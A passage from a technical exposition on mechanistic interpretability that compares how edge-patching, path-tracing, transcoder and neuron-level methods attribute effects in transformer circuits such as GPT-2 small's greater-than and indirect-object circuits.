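When the receiver is a head, the experimenter can measure its attention pattern as well as the score. An MLP has only one input and no attention pattern. If the score falls after a cut, the experimenter knows that the MLP used something the sender wrote, but not what it used or how.

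Hanna and colleagues reduced the vectors entering the MLPs to two dimensions and found the start years arranged in order around a curve. The outputs of head 7.10 had the same arrangement, while those of a head outside the circuit did not. However, deleting the two dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. A stronger edit, which removed everything a linear function could extract about the start year from the heads' outputs, lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs therefore probably don't rely mainly on the ordering.

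The receiver, MLP 10, has 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues corrupted each one's contribution to the logits separately, and most of these corruptions had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because a neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by its activation. It can raise a fixed set of years more or less strongly, but it cannot move the cutoff from 32 to 57. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

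*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks up the MLPs differently, splitting their output matrices into 9,208 units and ranking them by their estimated effect on the task. The top unit in layer 10 ranked 32nd overall. GPT-5.5 labelled it "numeric/year" after reading the passages of ordinary text that activated it most. The top units in layers 6 and 8 received labels such as "measure/unit" and "quantity", but some other units got vague ones such as "mixed lexical". Because the circuit relies heavily on MLPs, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses it to test transcoders, which stand in for MLPs and have more interpretable parts.

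These methods describe what the MLP writes. To connect their results to an edge, an experimenter has to cut the edge and record which neurons' activations change. This is the closest equivalent to watching an attention pattern shift.

### The effect of an edge depends on the other edges

Suppose two senders contribute $s$ and $t$ to a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(s+t-3)$. Both contributions are 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the neuron outputs 1 and 0 respectively. Cutting either edge alone in the clean run reduces the output to $\text{ReLU}(2-3)=0$. Restoring either edge alone in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0.

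Now suppose the receiver computes $\min(1, s+t)$, which a ReLU neuron and a constant can produce for positive inputs. Both contributions, $s$ and $t$, are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Cutting one edge in the clean run leaves the output unchanged at $\min(1,1)=1$. Restoring one edge in the corrupted run also gives the full output of 1.

| Receiver | Lost when either edge is cut | Recovered when either edge is restored | Sum of the two losses | Sum of the two recoveries |
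|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(s+t-3)$ | 100% | 0% | 200% | 0% |
| $\min(1,s+t)$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 200% |

The first receiver is an AND gate and the second an OR gate. In both cases, an edge's percentage depends on what the other edge carried during the test, so it can't be attributed to that edge alone. Averaging the two tests gives every edge 50%, which makes the shares add up to 100% but also makes the two receivers look the same.

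A head's value input behaves differently, because with the attention pattern and normalisation scale frozen, the head's output is a weighted sum of its values and so is linear in what the senders write. Suppose a head gives the start year an attention weight of 0.8, and two senders contribute 3 and 1 to the value there, or 0 each on the corrupted prompt. The head's output is then $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. Cutting the first edge lowers the output by 2.4, or 75%, and cutting the second lowers it by 0.8, or 25%. Restoring each edge recovers the same amount, and the shares add up to 100%.

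The agreement requires the same attention pattern in both runs. Cutting a value edge in the clean run leaves the clean pattern in place, but restoring one in the corrupted run uses the corrupted pattern. If the corrupted weight were 0.2, restoring the first edge would recover 0.6 instead of 2.4. Such a gap is plausible in the greater-than circuit, because head 7.10 attends much less to the start year when that year is 01. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that freezing the attention weights separates the paths through the weights from the paths through the values.

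An attention head's response to its query and key inputs is also nonlinear, because softmax makes each sender's effect on the attention weights depend on the other senders. But the head responds linearly to its value input once the attention pattern is frozen, and an MLP has no equivalent input. The experimenter could freeze which neurons are active, but the threshold is often the part of the computation being studied.

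An MLP can respond linearly even when its individual neurons are nonlinear. For positive $x$, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)+\min(1,x)=x$, so an AND-like neuron and an OR-like neuron with equal output weights can add up to an exactly linear response. Seeing how the whole receiver behaves between the two prompts requires running both tests on the same edge.

A small effect is also ambiguous. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) notes that the individual pathways could never cross a threshold, or they could be strong but cancel. In an MLP-only network that classifies handwritten digits, the paper traced 16,384 paths from one first-layer neuron through every combination of one neuron from each of the next two layers. The net effects through individual later neurons mostly had one sign, but the separate paths had larger positive and negative parts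 that cancelled. A single edge test at an MLP measures only the net effect.

Hanna and colleagues searched for senders only by cutting them one at a time. The heads they found all write the start year to the same place, so any one of them might be replaceable, and the search could have missed heads whose loss the others cover. The score of −36.6% makes this less serious, since any missed heads cannot sustain the behaviour without the circuit. Gradient estimates can also miss heads whose loss others cover.

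### Two definitions of a direct connection

Papers also differ on whether an MLP between two heads counts as part of their connection. Wang and colleagues' four-pass procedure recomputes the MLPs, so the "direct" connection from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9 includes four routes: through the residual stream alone, through MLP 7, through MLP 8, and through both in turn. Each additional MLP doubles the number of routes, so the 12 MLPs between a head in layer 0 and the final output give 4,096 routes.

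The stricter definition, which the basic edge test uses, also freezes the MLPs, so only the term the sender wrote changes at the receiver. This makes the third pass, which freezes the heads, unnecessary.

The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a head writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An MLP reads this and writes twice as much, and a later head reads the sum, $1+2=3$. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, corrupting the direct connection between the heads lowers the later head's input by 3. Under the strict definition, it lowers the input by only 1, because the other 2 comes through the MLP.

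Either definition works if the analyst applies it throughout. Treating the MLP as a conduit for one edge and as a receiver for another can count the same route twice. For example, if the analyst lists the connection between the heads with an effect of 3 and the edge from the first head to the MLP with an effect of 2, the total is 5 for an input of 3.

The choice matters especially in the greater-than circuit. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the direct connection from head 7.10 to the logits would include every route through MLPs 7 to 11. The circuit would then contain only heads, and its edges would include the comparison of years without showing where it happens. Hanna and colleagues kept the head's own edge to the logits separate from its routes through each MLP, so they could attribute the comparison to MLPs 9 to 11.

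The strict definition can mislead in the opposite direction. In the two-layer models that Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained, the previous-token signal reached the induction head's key mainly through an MLP. A strict test of the edge between the two heads would find little effect, and an analyst might conclude that the heads do not communicate. Wang and colleagues' definition suits testing whether one head influences another without going through a third, and the strict definition is necessary for any circuit that includes MLPs as components. Comparing the results of both tests shows how much of the influence depends on the MLPs between the heads.

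### Inputs that no prompt produces

Cutting the edge from head 7.10 to MLP 8 gives the MLP an input in which five heads encode a start year of 32 and head 7.10 encodes 01. No sentence of this form has two start years, so the MLP may never have received such a combined input in training.

Such a mixture can produce an effect that has nothing to do with either prompt. Consider a receiver that computes the size of the difference between two senders,

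$$\text{ReLU}(s-t)+\text{ReLU}(t-s),$$

where both senders write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 0 on both prompts, so the receiver does not help to tell them apart. Cutting one edge in the clean run makes the output 1, and restoring one in the corrupted run does the same. Both tests report an effect, and cutting both edges together reports none. Each of an MLP's thousands of neurons has its own threshold, so a mixture could switch on some that are silent on both prompts.

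Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give evidence that a closely matched corrupted prompt reduces the problem. GPT-2 small completes prompts about an organisation's estimate with a number 88.1% of the time. The researchers corrupted attention heads either by inserting outputs from the same prompt with a different number or by adding random noise to the input. Noise lowered the share of numerical completions to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1, while using a different number gave 88.0% and 88.3%. When they corrupted all heads, noise lowered the share to 26.9%, while using a different number left it at 88.1%.

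Part of this difference is intended, since noise also removes the information that the token is a number, which these two heads may help to detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also expect matched prompts to keep later components closer to their normal range, but they acknowledge that without a known correct answer, nobody can tell which method is more accurate. Their experiment replaced the outputs of whole heads, so it shows the value of matched prompts in general but does not measure the effect of mixing inputs at an MLP.

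The 01 prompt differs from the clean one by a single token, but no clean prompt uses 01, because Hanna and colleagues excluded the lowest year of each century. The embeddings of 02 to 09 also lie apart from those of the other years, and 01 may well lie with them. Repeating the edge tests with other replacement years, such as 50, would show whether the results depend on the choice of 01.

In the circuit-only run, all four MLPs read mixed inputs, with clean values from the circuit and 01 values from everything else. The run still scored 72.7%, so the mixture did not badly disrupt them. But cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%, so the circuit does not simply reproduce the model's behaviour more weakly.

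### Splitting an MLP's input

Some researchers have tried to give each sender its own part of an MLP's output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, presented at the AAAI conference, start from the fact that an MLP's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses. If $M$ is the MLP, $x$ the residual stream entering the layer and $a_h$ the output of head $h$ in that layer, they write

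$$M\Big(x+\sum_h a_h\Big) = M(x) + \sum_h M(a_h) + C ,$$

where $C$ is a *compensation* term, defined as whatever is needed to make the two sides equal. They divide it in two, one part for the interaction between the residual stream and the heads and one for the interaction among the heads. Each layer of GPT-2 small then consists of 29 components, of which 25 count as functional: 12 heads, the MLP's response to the residual stream, and the MLP's response to each of the 12 heads.

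The decomposition is exact only because $C$ is defined as the remainder, and any function can be decomposed this way. Its usefulness depends on how large $C$ is. In the $\text{ReLU}(s+t-3)$ example, the response to each sender alone is 0 and $C$ is 1, so the compensation term is the entire output. In the $\min(1,s+t)$ example, the response to each sender alone is 1 and $C$ is −1.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, the earlier version of the paper, note that the term vanishes only if the MLP has one input or none. Since this is unlikely in practice, they assume that all edges of the compensation term always exist. If $C$ then keeps its clean value while a search removes edges, the results for the two examples are reversed. Removing $s$ from the AND-like receiver takes away a response of 0, so the edge looks unnecessary although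 the neuron cannot work without it. Removing $s$ from the OR-like receiver takes away a response of 1, so the edge looks essential although $t$ would suffice.

$M(a_h)$ is the MLP's output when one head's contribution is its only input and everything else is set to zero, so it is a kind of sufficiency test. If the program recomputes $C$ after every cut, the result is the same as the ordinary edge test and the split adds nothing. The isolated inputs are also far from the MLP's normal inputs. In the paper's formula, each head's output is normalised separately, which rescales a faint contribution to about the same size as a strong one.

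Chen and colleagues use the decomposition to find *skill paths*, chains of components that respond to a general skill. They search for a circuit on each of three texts: the original, an altered version that lacks the skill, and another that contains only the last token. They keep the paths that appear in the original text's circuit but not in the other two. The skills are passing on the previous token, induction, and continuing a pattern from worked examples.

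Removing a skill's paths, between 325 and 622 of them, reduced agreement with the model's original answer from 100% to between 0% and 8%. Removing 500 random paths reduced it to between 18% and 30%. However, removing any one skill's paths reduced agreement about as much on the samples of every other skill. On the previous-token samples, for example, agreement fell to between 0% and 1% whichever skill's paths were removed. The paths are therefore important to the model's answers, but this experiment does not show that each set is specific to one skill.

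When the paper's method used ACDC as its underlying search, 68% of the edges in the greater-than paths also appeared in the previous-token paths, but only 13% appeared in the induction paths. In the circuits that ACDC found without the new method, the figures were 11% and 5%. Chen and colleagues interpret the overlaps as evidence that complex skills include simpler ones, and in particular that induction includes the previous-token skill. The greater-than figures do not fit a strict version of that claim, because if the induction paths contained every previous-token edge, they would also contain at least 68% of the greater-than edges. The paper's other main figure is that 74% of the induction edges are also previous-token edges, which does not show what share of the previous-token edges are induction edges.

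All of these results come from GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues list search time as a limitation, since it grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of components. The skill paths also cannot reproduce the model's output, because they leave out everything not specific to the skill, so Chen and colleagues do not run them as a circuit.

### Following one path at a time

Even if each edge in a chain passes its own test, the chain as a whole may not work. Chen, Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks, and survives. The boulder causes the ducking and the ducking causes the survival, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the survival. Likewise, a head may change an MLP's output, and the MLP's output may affect the answer, even though the particular change the head makes does not.

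Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, a paper from the BlackboxNLP workshop, measure a complete path from the input to the logits. The method, whose name stands for "isolating path effects", sends a change along the path and leaves every other route clean. For a path $a \to b \to c \to$ logits, where $x_b$ is the clean input of $b$ and $f_b$ the function it computes,

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \qquad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c+\Delta_b)-f_c(x_c).$$

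Here $x'_a$ is the corrupted input. To remove the path without a second prompt, the experimenter sets $\Delta_a=-f_a(x_a)$ instead. To measure the path's effect, the experimenter adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream and computes the logits. The change passes through the nonlinear function of each MLP on the path, without a linear approximation or a compensation term.

This solves the problem of the conduit, since an MLP is either a named step on the path or not on it at all, but effects can still be nonadditive. In the $\text{ReLU}(s+t-3)$ example, the paths through $s$ and $t$ each have an effect of −1, but removing both also changes the output by only −1. In the $\min$ example, each path alone has an effect of 0. At a single receiver, the method tests necessity and fails to account for backups in the same way.

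Testing every path is infeasible, so Brunello and colleagues start at the logits and extend a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This search also assumes that a complete path contributes at most as much as the partial path it extends. Cancellation breaks this assumption. If two senders change an MLP's input by +5 and −5, the MLP's output does not change between the prompts, so the search stops there. Yet each sender's own path could have a large effect.

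On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the much larger number of possible edges. The difference between the two definitions of a direct connection may also contribute, since a single edge in Wang and colleagues' circuit can correspond to several paths through MLPs.

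They also entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks circuit searches by two measures. The circuit performance ratio compares the circuit's performance with the model's, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance measures how much the two differ, and lower is better. The table shows the results on the indirect object task.

| Method | GPT-2 small: ratio | GPT-2 small: distance | Qwen-2.5: ratio | Qwen-2.5: distance |
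|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Patching one edge at a time | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, corrupted input | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

With a corrupted input, the method nearly matches ordinary edge patching on GPT-2 small. The benchmark scores edges, so Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by summing the scores of the paths that contain it, which discards much of what distinguishes a path method. On Qwen-2.5, the results are only slightly better than random, both on this task and on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the search found too few edges, because a model with more layers has many more candidate paths and the same edges recur in many of them.

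## Other receivers: the output, normalisation and transcoder features

An edge's effect depends on what the other edges carry when the receiver is an MLP, but very little when the receiver is the final output. The residual stream at the last token goes through only the final normalisation and a multiplication by the unembedding matrix to become the logits. Apart from the normalisation's division, both steps act on each sender's contribution separately.

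### Reading direct effects by projection

Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised residual stream. For the indirect object task, only the difference between the rows for "Mary" and "John" matters. Folding the normalisation's learned scale and its subtraction of the mean into that difference leaves a single direction $r$, and the logit difference is

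$$m = \frac{r \cdot x_{\text{out}}}{\sigma} + c = \sum_{u} \frac{r \cdot z_u}{\sigma} + c .$$

Here $x_{\text{out}}$ is the final residual stream at the last token, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $c$ is a constant from the normalisation's offset. The term for sender $u$ is its *direct effect* on the answer. One run of GPT-2 small without intervention gives all 157 direct effects.

A direct effect compares the sender with one that writes nothing. An edge test compares it with the same sender on the corrupted prompt, so the matching calculation projects the difference between the two outputs. If the experimenter holds the divisor at its value in the run being edited, then

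$$N = \frac{r\cdot(z_u-\tilde z_u)}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{r\cdot(z_u-\tilde z_u)}{\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the divisor in the corrupted run. Necessity and sufficiency then differ only by the ratio of the two divisors, which is the same for every sender, so both tests rank the edges identically. A head that adds 1 to Mary's lead on both prompts has a direct effect of 1 but no necessity or sufficiency.

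Projection measures only the edge into the output. It would assign little effect to the S-Inhibition heads, because they act mainly through the Name Movers' queries. Even a full list of contributions is not an explanation. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread splits a model's completion of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" into the paths that feed the output and measures what each one adds, but it remains unclear which of the underlying weights improve predictions in some context and which are noise that the model tolerates.

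### The divisor in the final normalisation

At the output, as at any receiver, changing one sender rescales the contributions of the others. Suppose $r\cdot x_{\text{out}}$ is 40 and $\sigma$ is 10, which gives a logit difference of 4 if the constant is zero. A head that supplies 10 of the 40 has a direct effect of 1. If setting its output to zero shrinks $\sigma$ to 9.5, the remaining 30 gives a logit difference of 3.16, so the measured loss is only 0.84. Another sender might write a large vector at right angles to $r$, so its direct effect is 0. If removing it shrinks $\sigma$ to 9, the logit difference rises to 4.44 and the sender looks harmful.

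Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so it can change the size of Mary's lead but, apart from the constant, cannot reverse it. The distortion is usually smaller when the replacement comes from a matched corrupted prompt, because the new vector tends to be about as long as the old one.

An experimenter can measure the distortion by cutting the edge twice, once with $\sigma$ recomputed and once with $\sigma$ held at its clean value. The difference between the two results is the normalisation's share of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

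### Probabilities bring the nonlinearity back

The sum is linear in the logits, and any measure that passes them through softmax loses this linearity. Suppose two senders each add 2 to the logit difference $m$ and only the two names compete, so the probability of "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The table shows the effect of one edge when the logit difference goes from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 4 on the clean one, and when it goes from −4 to 0.

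| Measure | Range from corrupted to clean | Lost when one edge is cut | Gained when one edge is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | either | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Probability | 0.02 to 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The output is an ADDER when measured by logit difference, but when measured by probability, the same two edges look like an OR gate at high probabilities and an AND gate at low ones. The percentages for the greater-than circuit need the same caution, because Hanna and colleagues based them on summed probabilities. Log-probability is not linear either, since it subtracts a term that depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

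### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a language model so that its internal receivers also add up their inputs. Their method produces an *attribution graph*, a map of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt.

The main obstacle is the MLP. They replaced it with a *transcoder*, a wider network trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had developed the approach on small models in 2024. A transcoder computes

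$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one *feature*. The feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, determines how strongly it responds to the input. The feature writes its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, to the residual stream. The training loss penalises large activations as well as errors, so only a few features are active on any token. People can often tell what a feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from one transcoder without knowing their origin and found 41 interpretable. For one GPT-2 small feature, the word pieces that contributed most were endings of European surnames such as "owsky" and "chenko".

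When a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later layer at the same token, the earlier feature contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt. An edge that passes through a real MLP has no such fixed part, because the slope of the MLP's response changes with its input.

Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which were ones the original model got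 right with less than 80% confidence.

### Making the edges linear

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
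3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the saved MLP output and the transcoder's version of it.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their saved values.

The result reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors makes the heads respond linearly to the outputs of earlier features, so only the features remain nonlinear. Their activation function, JumpReLU, passes an input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

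The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ then has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\cdot J_\ell\, e_t .$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up every linear route between these two vectors, through the residual stream and through the heads with their frozen patterns. One backward pass from $t$ gives the weights of all its incoming edges, which add up to the feature's input.

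For example, suppose $s$ has activation 4 on an earlier token and reaches $t$ through two heads. The first head gives that token an attention weight of 0.6, and the vector it moves has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder of $t$ per unit of $s$'s activation. For the second head, the corresponding values are 0.2 and −0.5. The two heads contribute $4\times0.6\times0.5=1.2$ and $4\times0.2\times(-0.5)=-0.4$, so the edge has weight 0.8.

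Cutting this edge lowers the input of $t$ by 0.8 whatever the other edges carry, but the effect on $t$'s activation depends on them. If the threshold is 1 and the other edges contribute 1.5, the activation falls from 2.3 to 1.5. If they contribute only 0.5, it falls from 1.3 to 0, because the remaining input is below the threshold. An attribution graph therefore still contains AND and OR gates, created by the features' thresholds.

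A receiver that adds its inputs and then applies a single threshold is also limited in what it can compute. Ameisen and colleagues show this with addition. A feature that detects "the sum is 5" would have to fire on 1+4 and 2+3. Its inputs on those two problems have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4, so if both of the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one of the second pair must too, neither of which sums to 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. On 36+59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains features that respond to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9, and these feed features for sums ending in 5.

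An edge in these graphs also covers a different part of the model from an edge in the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues joined heads through any MLPs between them, while Ameisen and colleagues join features through any heads between them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the completion "basketball" for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features for Michael Jordan had a direct edge to the "basketball" logit, although heads have to carry the information to the last token. That connection would be at least two edges in the basic edge test.

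### What the error nodes hold

Each difference added in step 3 becomes an *error node*, which represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges like any other sender but no incoming ones, because the features that produced the missing part are unknown. The largest transcoders still had a substantial normalised reconstruction error, about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

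One way to compare transcoders is by the share of the influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. In one example graph, this share was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each feature whose inputs are mostly explained, was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the separate ones.

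On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not link the refusal features to anything in the request.

### What the frozen parts hide

The freezing in step 4 removes every edge into a query or a key. In an example of induction, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The edge that explains the behaviour, from a previous-token head to the induction head's key, is missing from the graph.

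The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)". Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that they are crucial. How these features steer attention is still partly conjecture. When the 18-layer model turned "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" into the acronym NDAG, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, probably because it acted mainly on the attention patterns.

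Attention scores do decompose, though into pairs of edges. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to token $s$ from token $t$ is

$$q_t\cdot k_s = \sum_{u}\sum_{v} (W_Q\, z_{u,t})\cdot(W_K\, z_{v,s}),$$

with one term for every combination of a sender on the query side and a sender on the key side. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the main pair should be the current "Aunt" and the record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention in this way but note that the number of terms grows quadratically. With about 100 active features per token, a single score for a single head has 10,000 pairs. Catruna and Radoi broke down the scores of their induction heads similarly, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals behind individual attention decisions. Even a complete list of pairs explains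 only the score before the softmax.

The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. An edge that suppresses a feature in this way can determine the output, but the graph doesn't show its receiver. To find these receivers, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active on either. The Batkin prompts serve as the corrupted run.

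Each weight is exact only in the replacement model for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The replacement model can also reach the right output through different steps from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model passes the signal from layer to layer, the graph contains edges that the model does not have.

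### Testing the graphs in the original model

Because of these gaps, Ameisen and colleagues use a graph to generate hypotheses, then test them by intervening in the original model. They typically flip the sign of a group of related features, add the changed contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and measure how other features and the logits change.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given 36+59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 disrupted the features for the last digit of the sum but left those for its rough size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, with the last digit that 9+9 would give. This pattern did not fully hold, since suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6+6 would give.

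For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues computed how strongly each feature influences each later one along all routes in the graph. They then ablated the earlier feature in the original model and recorded the change in the later one. The computed influence and the recorded change had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the errors in size.

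These results support the graphs as a rough map, but they are weaker evidence about single edges. Ablating a feature cuts all its outgoing edges, and the 0.72 concerns influence along every route between two features. In the case studies, the experimenters also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They held attention patterns at their original values during the perturbations, so the tests could not detect cases where the real model would have attended elsewhere.

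A direct test of one edge would change a feature's contribution to one later feature while holding the features in between at their original values. A second run that lets the attention patterns recompute would show how much of the effect the first run missed by freezing them.

### Single neurons as receivers

A neuron has nearly the same form as a transcoder feature. In GPT-2 its input is one weighted sum, so projecting onto its input weights gives the contribution of each edge, just as projection does for the logits. Its output is its activation times one fixed vector. Since neurons belong to the original model, a graph built from them has no reconstruction errors and therefore no error nodes.

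Researchers turned to transcoders because a single neuron often fires on inputs that seem unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues found that their features did substantially better on every measure than neurons with the weaker activations set to zero. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence against neurons. He considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is included.

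The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL, while a 2023 project had managed to interpret 1.7%. The size of the change is uncertain because better tools and a broader standard of interpretability could both have contributed to the difference. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Neel Nanda's objection that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

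Two other results depend less on how one describes a neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which increased the loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for inputs that have little in common, such as those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

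If these findings hold up, they would mainly help experimenters interpret which neurons' activations change after an edge is cut, by showing what each neuron normally contributes. The list of affected neurons would depend on the prompt. For example, the edges that activate the "John" neuron for a question about passwords are probably not those that activate it for a question about the Bible, so an edge that is unnecessary on one prompt may be essential on another.

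The nonlinearity would remain. In the gated MLPs of most current models, a neuron's activation is a product,

$$\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(h\cdot x),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are two vectors of weights and SiLU is a smooth curve similar to GELU. Suppose one sender adds 1 to each of the two sums and the others add 2 to the first and 1 to the second, while on the corrupted prompt everything is 0. The clean activation is $2.86\times2=5.72$. Cutting the sender's edge reduces it to 1.76, a loss of 69%. Restoring the edge in the corrupted run gives 0.73, a gain of 13%.

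Researchers already test a head's query, key and value as separate inputs, and doing the same with the two sums removes some of this ambiguity. With the first factor frozen at 2.86, the response to the second is linear, and the sender's contribution through it is 2.86 in both tests. GPT-2's MLPs have no input of this kind.

Using neurons as receivers also greatly increases the number of edges. In GPT-2 small, the 1,014 edges into MLPs would become about 3.1 million edges into neurons, even if the senders remained whole heads and MLPs. Most of these edges will fail a necessity test. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An experimenter would therefore have to cut edges into groups of neurons. For some behaviours, the groups may be small enough to manage. *Language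 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

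## The same circuit judged by its components and by its edges

Arora and colleagues score a neuron circuit by setting every neuron outside it to its average over a dataset and letting the rest compute normally. Each neuron in the circuit still sends its output to every component that takes it as input, so the score doesn't test individual connections. Many published circuits also list the edges that matter, but researchers have often scored those circuits by their components too. Scoring only the listed edges can give a very different result.

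### Keeping a component and keeping an edge

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to run a circuit on its own. In *edge-level evaluation*, only the edges that the circuit lists carry clean values. In *source-level evaluation*, any component that sends at least one listed edge keeps all of its outgoing edges clean. If $C$ is the set of listed edges, the gates in the complement ablation are

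$$g^{\text{edge}}_{uv} = 1 \ \text{ if } (u\to v)\in C, \qquad g^{\text{source}}_{uv} = 1 \ \text{ if } (u\to w)\in C \text{ for some receiver } w,$$

and 0 otherwise. Listing one edge from a layer 7 head of GPT-2 small thus keeps all 150 of that head's outgoing edges in a source-level test. Ablating every component outside the circuit has the same effect, and most circuit studies run the test that way.

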